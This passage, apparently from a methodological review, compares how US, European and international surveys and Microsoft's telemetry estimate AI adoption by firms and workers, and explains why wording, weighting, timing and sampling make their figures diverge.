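Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The first round with the new wording gave about 17%. The two series don't overlap, so the effect of the wording can only be estimated. Allen reports that the share under the old wording rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, it would have risen by less than one point in the roughly two months between the series, so the new wording probably accounts for at least six points of the seven-point increase.

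The new series has kept rising. It was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026 and reached 24.6% by October. According to the Census Bureau's article, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI in May, compared with 34% in finance and 14% in retail.

The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and the answers have become more accurate. TechInformed reports on a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares these expectations with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

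The series broke a second time on 19 October 2026, when the questionnaire began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that the old name was AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The Bureau attributes the change to a presidential executive order. The examples also changed and now include generative tools for marketing, product design and coding. The marketing example may lead more firms to say yes, while the unfamiliar name may lead others to say no. The 24.6% is the last figure from before this change, and later figures won't be strictly comparable with it.

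### Would European questions find twice as many American users?

Bick and colleagues estimated what the European survey would have found in the US. That survey asks AI users which business functions they use AI for, so it measures both use for any purpose and use in production. In early 2025, 20% of EU firms used AI and 4% used it in production. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production processes, fewer than use it for marketing and sales (35%), administration (31%) or accounting (23%).

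Across European countries, the share of firms using AI in production and the share using it for any purpose have a correlation of 0.86. About 7% of US firms used AI in production in early 2025, a higher share than in any European country except Sweden and Austria. If the European relationship also holds in the US, about 34% of US firms were using AI for some purpose, nearly the same share as in the Netherlands.

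The new US question yielded only half as many in November 2025, even though firms had had most of a year to adopt more AI. The gap is wider if the same method starts from the US production rate in October 2025, which had reached 10%. It then predicts 45.4%, but this prediction is less reliable because no European country had a production rate above 9%.

Chance differences between countries don't explain the gap. Any-purpose rates had a standard deviation of 10 points across the European countries in 2025. A correlation of 0.86 leaves about half of this spread unexplained, or roughly 5 points. If the US were typical of the group, its true rate would probably be within about 10 points of the projection, between 24% and 44%. The 17% is well below this range.

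Bick and colleagues consider several differences between the surveys:

- **Firm size.** The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees. Leaving them out of the US data hardly changes the result, because the smallest American firms use AI about as often as somewhat larger ones. In the autumn of 2026, the rates were 23.3% for firms with up to four employees and 22.1% for those with 10 to 19, according to Willison.
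- **Wording.** A list of eight technologies may remind respondents of tools they would otherwise overlook. The Census Bureau has twice added detailed AI questions to its survey, once listing 18 technologies and once 15 business functions, and both times it found higher rates than with the standard question. But the added questions covered the previous six months instead of two weeks, so the longer period may explain part of the increase.
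- **Reference period.** European firms report what they use now. A firm that uses AI once a month could truthfully tick a box in Europe and answer no in the US.
- **Respondent.** The person in charge of computing should know more about a firm's AI than whoever happens to fill in the American form. Suppose that every American firm that answered "Do not know" was in fact using AI. The rate at the end of 2025 would then rise from 18% to 28% or 29%, which is still below the projection. Respondents who wrongly answered no could account for more.

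Bick and colleagues' European figures exclude finance, but the American average includes it. Finance has one of the highest rates of AI use in the US, so including it raises the American average slightly and can't explain why that average is low.

The projection also assumes that firms in both places understand "production" in the same way, which is doubtful. The European question gives examples such as predictive maintenance, tools that find defects in products, inspection drones and assembly robots. A consultant who drafts clients' reports with a chatbot is using AI to produce a service, and so could well say yes to the old American question, but would find nothing similar among the European examples. The jumps that Allen reports imply that about 23% of professional services firms and 5% of manufacturers said yes to the old question, so many service firms did count their AI use as production.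 If some of them would have reported that use under another function in the European survey, the US production rate of 7% is too high for the comparison, and so is the projected 34%.

The American data also suggest a figure below 34%. Broadening the US question multiplied the rate by about 1.7, far less than the European ratio of five. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Census Bureau's detailed questions of winter 2025–26. It found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function and that in 23% of firms workers used it for their tasks. The share of firms in at least one of these groups lies between 23% and 41%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Most firms that use AI in a business function probably also have workers who use it, which would put the share nearer 23%. The standard question therefore probably misses some firms, but fewer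 than the projection implies. Giving the European list to a random half of one American panel would test this directly.

### The eighth technology

The European series may also have a break in 2025, when Eurostat added the generation of pictures, video and sound to its list of AI uses. A firm that used AI only for this purpose in both years would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and as a user in 2025. The share of EU firms using AI was 7.7% in 2021, about 8% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

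In its first year, 9.5% of firms ticked the new category, second only to text analysis at 11.8%, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. These totals don't show how much of the 6.5-point increase comes from the longer list. If none of those firms had used any other listed technology, the overall rate without the new category would have been 10.5%, lower than in 2024. The new category would have added nothing to the overall rate if all of them had also used another listed technology.

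The new category probably had a modest effect. The rate rose by 5.5 points between 2023 and 2024, when the list stayed the same. If it had risen by the same amount again, the new category would account for about one point, though growth may have sped up or slowed down. Bick and colleagues point out that tools for making images and sound improved greatly between early 2024 and early 2025. Firms that ticked the new box may therefore have started using the technology only recently, in which case most of the increase reflects real growth in AI use.

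Eurostat could settle the question by publishing the 2025 rate for the original seven technologies. The national offices have each firm's answers, so it would need no new survey. Separate results for each country would help too, because small design agencies and shops that make advertisements with AI may be more common in some countries than in others. Denmark had the highest rate in 2025 (42%) and the largest increase (14.5 points), according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

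### Counting firms or counting workers

All the official rates so far count each firm equally, unlike the Atlanta Fed's 78%, which weights firms by employment. Bonney and colleagues report that weighting the Census Bureau's winter survey by employment raised the share of firms using AI in a business function from 18% to 32%, and the share where workers use AI for their tasks from 23% to 41%.

The American data by firm size show why. The table combines Allen's figures on the size of US firms with the rates that Willison averaged over six survey rounds up to 4 October 2026. The rate for the smallest class is a simple average of the rates for four narrower classes.

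| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the rates by each size class's share of firms gives an overall rate of 23%, and weighting them by share of employment gives 34%. The true employment-weighted rate is probably higher than 34%, because the top class includes both firms with 300 employees and firms with 100,000. Bonney and colleagues find that 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI.

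Eurostat's published rates are shares of firms, so small firms dominate them even though the survey leaves out the very smallest. Two countries can have the same rate in every size class and still report different national rates, because large employers make up a larger share of firms in one of them. A statistical office that also publishes rates weighted by employment lets users separate this effect from real differences in adoption. It can do so without asking firms new questions, since it already knows roughly how many people each one employs.

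### Why executives report so much more

Surveys of senior executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. The US part is the Atlanta Fed survey that produced the 78%. The share of firms using AI was 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Executives could choose from six technologies, such as robotics and text generation with large language models, or tick "other".

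Germany offers the clearest comparison, because the question closely resembles Eurostat's. The rate is 65% in the executive survey and 26% in Eurostat's. Executives may know more about what their firms do, which could help explain the gap with the American survey. It would explain much less of the gap with Eurostat's, because that survey already goes to the person responsible for computing.

Timing explains some of the difference. Firms answered Eurostat's survey in early 2025, while the German executives answered theirs in January 2026. In a UK panel surveyed twice, the rate rose from 61% in February–April 2025 to 71% the following winter. A similar rise in Germany would leave almost 30 percentage points of the difference unexplained.

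The St. Louis Fed summary attributes much of the gap between executive and official surveys to weighting, but Bick and colleagues call the effect modest in their paper. Without employment weights, the rate of AI use in the US executive survey falls only from 78% to 69%.

Removing the weights doesn't turn the 69% into a rate for all American firms, because large firms are overrepresented in the sample. In Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees, less than 1% of all US firms, gave 27% of the answers. Their large share of the sample is the main reason the weighting matters little. Reweighting to match the actual mix of firm sizes would lower the rate further. The German panel, by contrast, is open even to firms with a single employee.

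The order of the questions may also raise reported use by firms. The survey asked executives about their own use of AI before asking about their firm's. A chief executive who has just reported using a chatbot for an hour a week may count this as use by the firm. Executives in the four countries used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all. Allen suggests that senior leaders may also feel pressure to present their firms as AI users. Neither effect has been measured.

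The people who join such panels may also run unusual firms. Researchers recruit executives for the US and UK panels by telephone, with the support of a central bank, and the executives fill in the surveys regularly without pay. This lets staff check that respondents are who they say they are, which is difficult in paid online surveys. But executives who take part every month may manage their firms more systematically than others do, and in the UK such firms use AI more. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), 20% of firms in the top tenth for structured management used AI, compared with 2% in the bottom tenth. Yotzov and colleagues show that their American and British panels track national output and employment well over ten years. That is reassuring about the panels in general but doesn't test whether they contain too many AI users.

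Bick and colleagues suggest matching the sample to the actual mix of firm sizes and dropping the question on personal use, to see how far the rate falls. Until someone does this, the executive surveys are more useful for tracking changes than for measuring how many firms use AI. The increase from 61% to 71% in the UK is informative because the panel and the question stayed the same. The differences between countries are less certain. All four panels answered the same question, but the researchers recruited them differently, and the Australian panel had only 602 firms.

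### Other national and European surveys

National surveys vary at least as much. For the UK, Bick and colleagues use the ONS's Management and Expectations Survey, in which 9% of firms reported using AI in late 2023. Like Eurostat's survey, it covers firms with 10 or more employees, but it leaves out finance and agriculture and asks about AI in general instead of giving a list. A few months later, Eurostat found a rate of 13.5% in the EU. The lower British rate is surprising, because British workers report more AI use than workers in any of the five EU countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. British firms may have been slower than their workers to adopt AI. Or firms may be less likely to report AI use when asked a general question than when given a list, which would fit the American experience.

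Other British figures are much higher. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Institute of Directors in which 49% of businesses used AI, and another in which 25% had made specific investments in it by 2024. The UK government now runs a more detailed survey. Its October 2026 report, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covers both adoption and intensity of use, including the share of staff who use AI, how often firms use it and what they spend on it.

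A wider definition of AI use can double the reported rate. In a Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger EU firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Algorithmic management means digital systems that help organise work or support decisions about tasks, schedules and staff, and only some of them use AI. A firm whose software plans shifts by fixed rules could count as a user, so the 42% can't be read as growth from Eurostat's 20%.

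Two surveys of the same country can differ widely, as they do in Denmark. Statistics Denmark takes part in the Eurostat survey and has also run its own survey on AI, which Pulito and colleagues analyse. This second survey covers private firms with at least five employees and asks about generative AI separately from older technologies such as machine learning. The Eurostat figure for 2024 comes from EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*.

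| Date | Survey | What counts as use | Danish firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Eurostat, 10 or more employees | Any of seven AI technologies | 27.6% |
| Autumn 2024 | Statistics Denmark, 5 or more employees | Generative AI only | About half |
| Early 2025 | Eurostat, 10 or more employees | Any of eight AI technologies | 42.0% |

The middle figure should be lower than the last one because it is from a few months earlier, covers fewer technologies and includes smaller firms, which usually use AI less. One likely reason it is higher is that it describes the firms that answered, which were larger than average. Across both rounds of the survey, respondents had 90 employees on average, compared with 36 for all Danish firms of this kind. Weighting brings the respondents' average down to 38. Only 18.9% of the firms surveyed in autumn 2024 responded, and those already interested in AI may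 have been more willing to complete a questionnaire about it. Eurostat asks about AI in a general survey on computing, which probably attracts fewer AI enthusiasts.

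## Surveys of workers and households

Firms can't report AI use that their employees don't tell them about. A firm may truthfully answer that it doesn't use AI even though a worker there pastes meeting notes into a chatbot on her own phone. Even a well-informed manager has little idea how many hours a week she spends using it. Surveys of workers and households can cover this informal use and ask how often people use AI and for which tasks.

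Surveys of workers and households can miss AI use that respondents don't recognize. A driver may not know that machine learning planned the day's route, and someone who reads the AI summary above a list of search results may not think of it as using AI. Firms know more about such built-in systems, and only firms can report what they spend on them.

### One questionnaire in seven countries

Bick and colleagues asked workers in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden the same questions. About 5,000 people per country answered in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. All were aged 18 to 67 (18 to 63 in France) and had worked in the previous week. After reading a short definition of generative AI that named ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, they answered yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

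The respondents belong to a panel run by Bilendi, a commercial survey company that recruits people online, so they are not a random sample. Bick and colleagues set quotas for sex, age, education, income and region, then weighted the answers to match official labour force surveys on these and a few other characteristics, such as whether people live with a partner or children.

As in the firm surveys, weights can't correct for people interested in AI being more likely to take part. The US evidence is somewhat reassuring, because ChatGPT use in the American survey on which this one is modelled closely matches the result of another survey, which sampled postal addresses at random and included people without internet access. Bick and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because respondents overlook built-in AI, but that holds only if the panel doesn't over-represent AI users.

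The order of the questions also matters. In 2025, Bick and colleagues first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who said they had whether they used it. In an American experiment, a randomly chosen group was asked about use straight away, and more of them reported using it. Some people may say they have never heard of something to avoid further questions. Bick and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with similar results and adjusted the 2025 rates upwards. The growth they report between the two rounds therefore depends on the effect having been equally large in both.

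In early 2026, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs. European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK and averaged 32%. Since the previous survey round, the US rate had risen by 3.6 percentage points, while the rates in Germany, France and Italy had risen by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. With samples of this size, chance alone can move a country's rate by about two points between rounds, so use in those three countries may have not changed or may have grown by two or three points.

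The gap is wider in hours of use than in the share of workers who use AI. US workers spent 5.2% of all working hours using generative AI, about twice the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. These figures are rough because respondents chose from broad ranges of daily use. For example, Bick and colleagues counted "1–4 hours" as two and a half hours, or 31% of an eight-hour day, but the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 50%. They applied the same rule in every country, so the comparisons between countries are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

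### Eurostat's three-month question

Eurostat has coordinated a yearly survey of technology use in households since 2002. National statistical offices run it in all EU countries and several others, mostly in the second quarter. It covers people aged 16 to 74 in private households. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1864* (2026) keeps this scope.

Eurostat's survey added questions on generative AI only in 2025, because changing the questionnaire takes a long time. *Measuring how people use AI* (Attwenger, 2024) gives the timetable for the 2023 round. Eurostat and the national offices drafted the questionnaire in 2021 and approved it in February 2022, and the legal acts were published that autumn. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, too late for the 2023 survey.

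The 2025 questionnaire asks whether people have used generative AI tools in the last three months "to create content like text, images, programming code, or videos". Those who say yes then select one or more purposes from private, work and education. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used such tools and that 46.1% of these users had done so for work, which is about 15% of the age group.

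That 15% includes students and pensioners in the denominator, so it can't be compared with a share of workers. In Latvia, for example, 24.8% of internet users had used AI for work in 2026, but the share was 33.2% among those with a job, according to the national statistics office's release *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, 2026). The share among all internet users was 15.5% a year earlier, so results from 2025 are already well out of date.

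#### Why the two surveys disagree about Italy and Germany

Eurostat also publishes rates by age and employment status, which allowed Bick and colleagues to compare the two surveys for workers aged 25 to 64. The correlation between the two sets of country rates is 0.88, but only five EU countries are in both surveys. The rates differ by 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, by 9.9 in Germany and by 12.5 in Italy. The gap between Italy and any of the first three countries therefore changes by about nine points or more depending on the survey. In Bick and colleagues' own results, the gap between Italy and the UK is only 11 points.

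The reference period does not seem to explain why Eurostat's rate for Italy is lower than the one based on a "Do you use" question. "Do you use" suggests a habit, while Eurostat's three-month window also catches someone who tried a chatbot once, so Eurostat's rate should be higher. The length of the window can matter a great deal. In an Italian survey from April 2024, cited by Bick and colleagues, 36.7% of adults had used AI in the past 12 months, but only 20.1% in the past month. About a year later, Eurostat found that 19.9% of Italians had used generative AI in the previous three months. Compared with the earlier past-month figure, that would imply no growth in a year, even with a window three times as long.

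Something must therefore lower Eurostat's Italian figure. It may be the phrase about creating content in Eurostat's question. In Bick and colleagues' surveys, 51% of users looked up facts with AI and 46% used it to interpret, translate or summarise, and people who use it only for these tasks might answer no to Eurostat. But this wording should lower the rate in France as much as in Italy, unless the translations differ or Italians use AI differently. Differences between the samples may explain more. An online panel differs most from the general workforce where fewer people are at ease online, and national offices differ in how they reach and interview people. Timing is not the cause, since use in Germany and Italy hardly rose between Bick and colleagues' two rounds.

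Nobody has tested these explanations. Asking Eurostat's question of half the next Bilendi sample in Italy and Germany would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the sample.

### How much of the US lead comes from the mix of jobs

American workers may use AI more because more of them have the kinds of jobs in which people everywhere use it. To measure this, Bick and colleagues split the gap between the US and each European country into two parts:

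gap = (*X* − *X*US) × *b*US + *X* × (*b* − *b*US)

Here *X* stands for the shares of a country's workers in each group (by education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size) and *b* for how strongly membership of each group raises or lowers AI use. The first part is the difference in the mix of workers and firms, valued at American rates of use. The second is what remains: people in the same groups using AI more in one country than in the other. (The paper prints US shares in the second part as well, but then the two parts don't add up to the gap.)

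AI use in Europe is on average 10.9 percentage points lower than in the US. Differences in the mix of workers and firms account for 6.1 of those points, or about 55%. Occupation, industry and firm size make up two-thirds of the 6.1 points and demographics one-third. The role of the mix varies widely by country. In Sweden it explains the entire gap. The UK's mix is more favourable to AI use than the American one, so with American workers and firms the UK's rate would be even lower.

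The split also depends on weighting the differences by American rates of AI use. In the US, 53% of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees use AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than 10. This gap is smaller in Germany, France and Italy, so firm size would explain less at European rates.

#### What happens when the codes differ

The calculation only works if the same job gets the same code in every country. In an invented example, 60% of American workers have office jobs, and 60% of office workers and 15% of other workers use AI, so the overall rate is 42%. In a European country, 45% have office jobs, and 50% of office workers and 10% of other workers use AI, so the overall rate is 28%. If the European coders also counted another 10% of the workforce as office staff, the recorded share of office jobs would rise to 55%, and the two countries' job mixes would look more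 alike than they are.

| | Correct codes | With miscoding |
|---|---|---|
| European workers coded as office staff | 45% | 55% |
| Gap due to job mix | 6.75 points | 2.25 points |
| Remaining gap | 7.25 points | 11.75 points |
| Total gap | 14 points | 14 points |

The share of the gap explained by job mix drops from 48% to 16%, even though nobody's job or AI use has changed. About half of the gap exists because the country has fewer office jobs, but a government that relied on the second column would conclude that its workers are slow to use AI in the jobs they have.

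Bick and colleagues used the 22 major groups of the US SOC in all seven countries instead of national codes. As a result, they couldn't check the European job mix against official statistics, which use ISCO and have no direct match to the US groups. In the US, the survey's occupation shares have a correlation of 0.82 with those in the official labour force survey. The weights don't correct for occupation, so any error in these shares directly affects the 55% figure.

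For industries they used NACE, the EU classification, which did allow a check against official industry shares. The average correlation is 0.79. Converting US industry data to NACE causes small mismatches like those described for occupations. For example, the US system groups waste management with administrative services, while NACE groups it with water supply.

When Bick and colleagues also account for whether employers encourage AI use, their calculation explains more than 95% of the gap for five of the six countries and 67% for the UK. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if not. But workers reported both their own AI use and their employer's encouragement, and some employers may encourage AI because their staff already use it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that encouragement is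 associated with the gap than that it caused the gap.

### Exposure and use in 35 countries

Online panels cover few countries. The European Working Conditions Survey, run by the EU agency Eurofound, covers 35 (the EU members, Norway, Switzerland and several candidate countries). Interviewers visited about 36,600 randomly selected workers in 2024, mostly in the first half of the year. They asked whether people's jobs involve using AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and similar tools as examples.

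Henseke reports that 12% said yes, with rates ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. With about 1,000 interviews per country, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of at least two points. The month of the interview may add to that error, because AI use can rise quickly. In the UK, the share of workers using AI software rose from 15% to 24% between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, about one point a month.

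Henseke then compared these answers with exposure scores. His index applies Eloundou and colleagues' method to the tasks in PIAAC, the OECD's skills survey, with language models as raters. An occupation's score is the share of its workers whose jobs are in the most exposed fifth. He matched the scores to workers by two-digit ISCO code. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, 1.5% of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with a 10.1 percentage point increase in use. This falls to 4.9 points after he controls for education, computer use, industry and other differences between workers and workplaces.

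Exposure scores thus predict fairly well which occupations use AI, but they predict less well who uses it within an occupation. Men were 4.1 points more likely than women to use AI, and in the most exposed occupations the gap within the same occupation group was 7.5 points. Murugan and colleagues found that women have higher average exposure in most countries, so a forecast based on exposure alone would wrongly predict that women use AI more than men.

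#### Why the link is weak in some countries

The link between exposure and use varies widely by country. It is strongest where overall use is highest (r = 0.89) and close to zero in Romania and Portugal. Henseke takes this as evidence that workers in exposed jobs need the right conditions to use AI, above all regular computer use, followed by workplace training.

However, part of the pattern could be arithmetic. If the rate in every occupation doubles, both the average and the difference between exposed and unexposed occupations double. Errors in the scores may also contribute. Each occupation gets the same score in every country, including several that did not take part in PIAAC in 2023. If the scores fit a country's jobs badly, the measured link there will be too weak. This may be one reason exposure hardly predicts who uses AI in Kosovo and Montenegro, even though a fair number of people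 there use it.

#### Workers and firms compared

Henseke also checked the survey against Eurostat's data on firms. Across 303 combinations of country and industry, the correlation between the share of workers using AI and the share of firms using it is 0.86. Among employees in EU organisations of the kind that Eurostat covers, 13.8% use AI, almost the same as the 13.5% of firms that used it in 2024.

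The correlation is good evidence that both surveys find higher AI use in the same countries and industries. The matching levels prove little, because two differences between the measures happened to cancel out in 2024 and may not do so again. Large firms adopt AI more often, so the share of employees who work in an AI-using firm must be well above 13.5%, but many of those employees don't use AI themselves.

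Surveys of workers across several European countries give very different estimates of how many use AI. Henseke cites a telephone survey in which 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" in the past year. In a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of about 20,000 people in 11 euro area countries, the share of workers using AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). A later ECB analysis found that 44% use it at least once a week and about 18% use it daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

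| Survey | Answers from | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Conditions Survey, 35 countries | Mostly early 2024 | AI at work, no set period | 12% of workers |
| EU telephone survey | 2024–25 | "AI-powered tools" for work, past 12 months | 30% of workers |
| Eurostat household survey | Mostly spring 2025 | Generative AI for work, past three months | 15% of people aged 16–74 |
| Bick and colleagues, six countries | Early 2026 | Generative AI for the job, no set period | 32% of workers |
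| ECB, 11 countries | 2026 | AI at work | 52% of workers |
| ECB, same survey | 2026 | AI at work, at least weekly | 44% of workers |

Reported use more than quadruples in two years from the top of the table to the bottom. Some of that growth is real, since the ECB's own series doubled, but the date, question, group of countries and denominator all change from row to row. The similarity between the ECB's 44% and the American 43% does not show that the euro area has caught up, because the American figure is older, comes from a different panel and covers only generative AI.

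### Questions for every country

Outside Europe and a few other rich countries, the first problem is getting comparable questions into national surveys. In 2025, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that gathers statistics on digital technology, set up a group of statisticians, policymakers and academics to work on this. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes five priority indicators for household surveys. Several national questionnaires already include similar questions.

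| Indicator | Example from an existing survey |
|---|---|
| Use of AI | Brazil: use in the last three months of tools such as ChatGPT or WhatsApp's Meta AI |
| Awareness | Austria: how people rate their own knowledge of AI |
| Frequency | Austria: how often people used the tools in the last three months |
| Domain | Eurostat: private life, work or education |
| Activity | Brazil: a list of specific uses that the interviewer reads out |

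The group also recommends a common definition of AI, as technology that imitates "logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity". The definition is for people who design questionnaires and train interviewers. Questions for respondents should use plainer words, because a technical definition could confuse people, especially in countries with many languages or low literacy. Simply asking "Have you used AI?" also works badly, because people don't know what counts as AI.

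Surveys should cover only conscious use, where people know that they are using AI, because respondents cannot report use they are unaware of. As AI is built into phones and office software, household surveys will miss a growing share of its use, and conscious use could level off while total use keeps rising.

The group's members disagreed on whether to ask about activities, such as generating an image, or domains, such as education. Activities are easier to recognise, but the list needs constant updating, which breaks the series. Eurostat may have broken its series for firms this way when it added an eighth technology. Domains stay the same for years but mean little to people unless the question gives examples. The group postponed the choice until statistical offices have run cognitive tests, in which researchers ask people how they understood a question.

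The proposal leaves out two details that directly affect comparability. It calls for "a defined timeframe" but doesn't specify one. The surveys the group compared ask about use in the past month in the UK, the past three months in Brazil and Slovenia, the past 12 months in Colombia and at any time in Austria. The Italian figures above suggest that asking about 12 months instead of one can nearly double the result. The proposal also doesn't specify the order of the questions. The group considers awareness necessary for interpreting answers about use, so survey designers might ask about it first, which lowered reported use in Bick and colleagues' experiment.

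#### What countries have adopted

The wider ITU expert group accepted the recommendations in September 2025, although some members worried about the length of questionnaires, according to the meeting summary by ITU (2025). The group extended the subgroup's mandate so that the subgroup could propose question sets and assess whether AI belongs among ITU's core indicators, the standard list that countries are asked to collect. A second report, ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2026), went to the group's meeting in September 2026. Countries have so far agreed more on what to measure than on how to ask about it. Once they settle the wording, a new question still takes about two years to reach respondents in the EU, judging by Eurostat's timetable.

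None of the national questionnaires in ITU's 2025 comparison comes from a low-income country. The comparison covers Austria, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Slovenia, South Korea and the UK, of which Brazil and Colombia are the poorest, along with Eurostat's survey and one by the United Nations Development Programme. The list is based on what the group's members knew, so it may miss some surveys, but it contains no evidence that any low-income country regularly collects official figures on AI use.

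A questionnaire copied from Europe could miss many AI users in places where people mostly go online through a messaging app. Eurostat's question doesn't name the AI assistant inside WhatsApp, as Brazil's does. Interviewers who visit in person can explain questions where literacy is low, but visits cost far more than the few dollars that Bilendi charged for each completed online survey.

For now, some researchers estimate AI use in poorer countries from other data. Liu and Wang compared countries in 2024 using web traffic and Google searches, and found more AI use in countries with younger populations, better English and better digital infrastructure. Such data can't show who uses AI at work, as Henseke points out.

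## Country usage figures from AI companies

Getting a question on AI into the EU's household survey takes about two years, and low-income countries rarely ask one at all. Software companies already collect usage data automatically, known as telemetry, in rich and poor countries alike. Microsoft now publishes an AI adoption rate for 147 economies every quarter, and OpenAI publishes some monthly figures for more than 100 countries. Frequent data also help to date sudden changes. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Microsoft's method, reports a sharp rise in use after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, which a yearly survey could not have tied to that month.

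These records describe accounts and devices, so they usually lack details that labour statisticians want, such as the user's occupation, employer and level of education. Each company has data only on its own products or, in Microsoft's case, on devices that run its software. Companies also decide what to publish and how to define it. Several pledged at a summit in New Delhi in 2026 to publish usage statistics, but the wording that Murugan and colleagues quote contains no common definition.

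### How Microsoft arrives at a country's rate

Microsoft's AI User Share is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period. It starts with data from Windows PCs and tablets, of which there are more than a billion according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The data show whether a user visited one of a list of AI sites, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Microsoft's own Copilot. Microsoft then adjusts the figures to account for the many people who have no Windows device, refuse to send data or use AI on a phone.

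The table applies Misra and colleagues' steps to an invented country. Its Windows users send data half as often as the world average. It has 0.45 PCs and tablets per working-age person, compared with 0.05 in the country with the fewest and 0.95 in the country at the 90th percentile. Its phones generate 1.2 times as much web traffic as its desktops.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Windows users who visited an AI site | Observed | 40% |
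| Blend with the world average of 30% | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 30% | 35% |
| Access to a PC or tablet | (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.9 + 0.1 | 0.50 |
| AI users on desktops, as a share of people aged 15–64 | 35% × 0.50 | 17.5% |
| AI users on phones | 17.5% × 1.2 | 21.0% |
| People counted twice | 17.5% × 21.0% | 3.7% |
| AI User Share | 17.5% + 21.0% − 3.7% | 34.8% |

Only the 40% is a direct observation of AI use, and even that depends on which users are included. Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of tracked activity in a month, counting all activity and not just time spent on AI, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Misra and colleagues use this threshold to exclude people who do most of their computing elsewhere. But those who remain use computers more, and are probably more likely to use AI, than the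 people to whom the method then applies their rate. The list of 19 tools, on the other hand, lowers the measured rate because it leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

Where fewer users than average agree to send data, Microsoft blends the country's rate with the world average. The lower the share who agree, the more weight the world average gets. This keeps a small, unrepresentative sample from producing an extreme figure, but it also makes countries look more alike. If users in two countries agree to send data half as often as average, and the observed rates are 40% and 20%, the blended rates are 35% and 25%, halving the difference. Misra and colleagues say the problem is greatest in parts of Europe, where governments also have the best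 surveys for comparison.

**Device access.** The factor of 0.50 is a position on a scale, not the share of people who have a computer. The country with the fewest devices always gets 0.10, and the country at the 90th percentile gets 1, as if everyone there had a PC or tablet. In the example, the country with 0.05 devices per person is treated as if it had twice as many. The added constant is meant to prevent unrealistically low estimates in poor countries, but its size does not come from any survey of device ownership.

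About half of the invented country's estimated AI users come from the assumption that people split their AI use between phones and desktops as they split their web use. With a phone-to-desktop ratio of 3 instead of 1.2, the same desktop data would give a rate of 60.8%. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its region's average, Microsoft replaces it with that average, so a slightly higher ratio can produce a much lower rate. In a region with an average of 1, a country with a ratio of 1.8 would get 43.5%, and one with a ratio of 1.9 would get 31.9%.

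The method assumes that using AI on a desktop and using it on a phone are unrelated. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who do one are more likely to do the other, so the estimated rate is somewhat too high. If every desktop user in the example also used AI on a phone, the true rate would be 21%, not 34.8%.

Microsoft doesn't make separate estimates for small countries or those with little data. It groups Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and five of their neighbours into one East African region with a single rate, so its data can't show differences among them.

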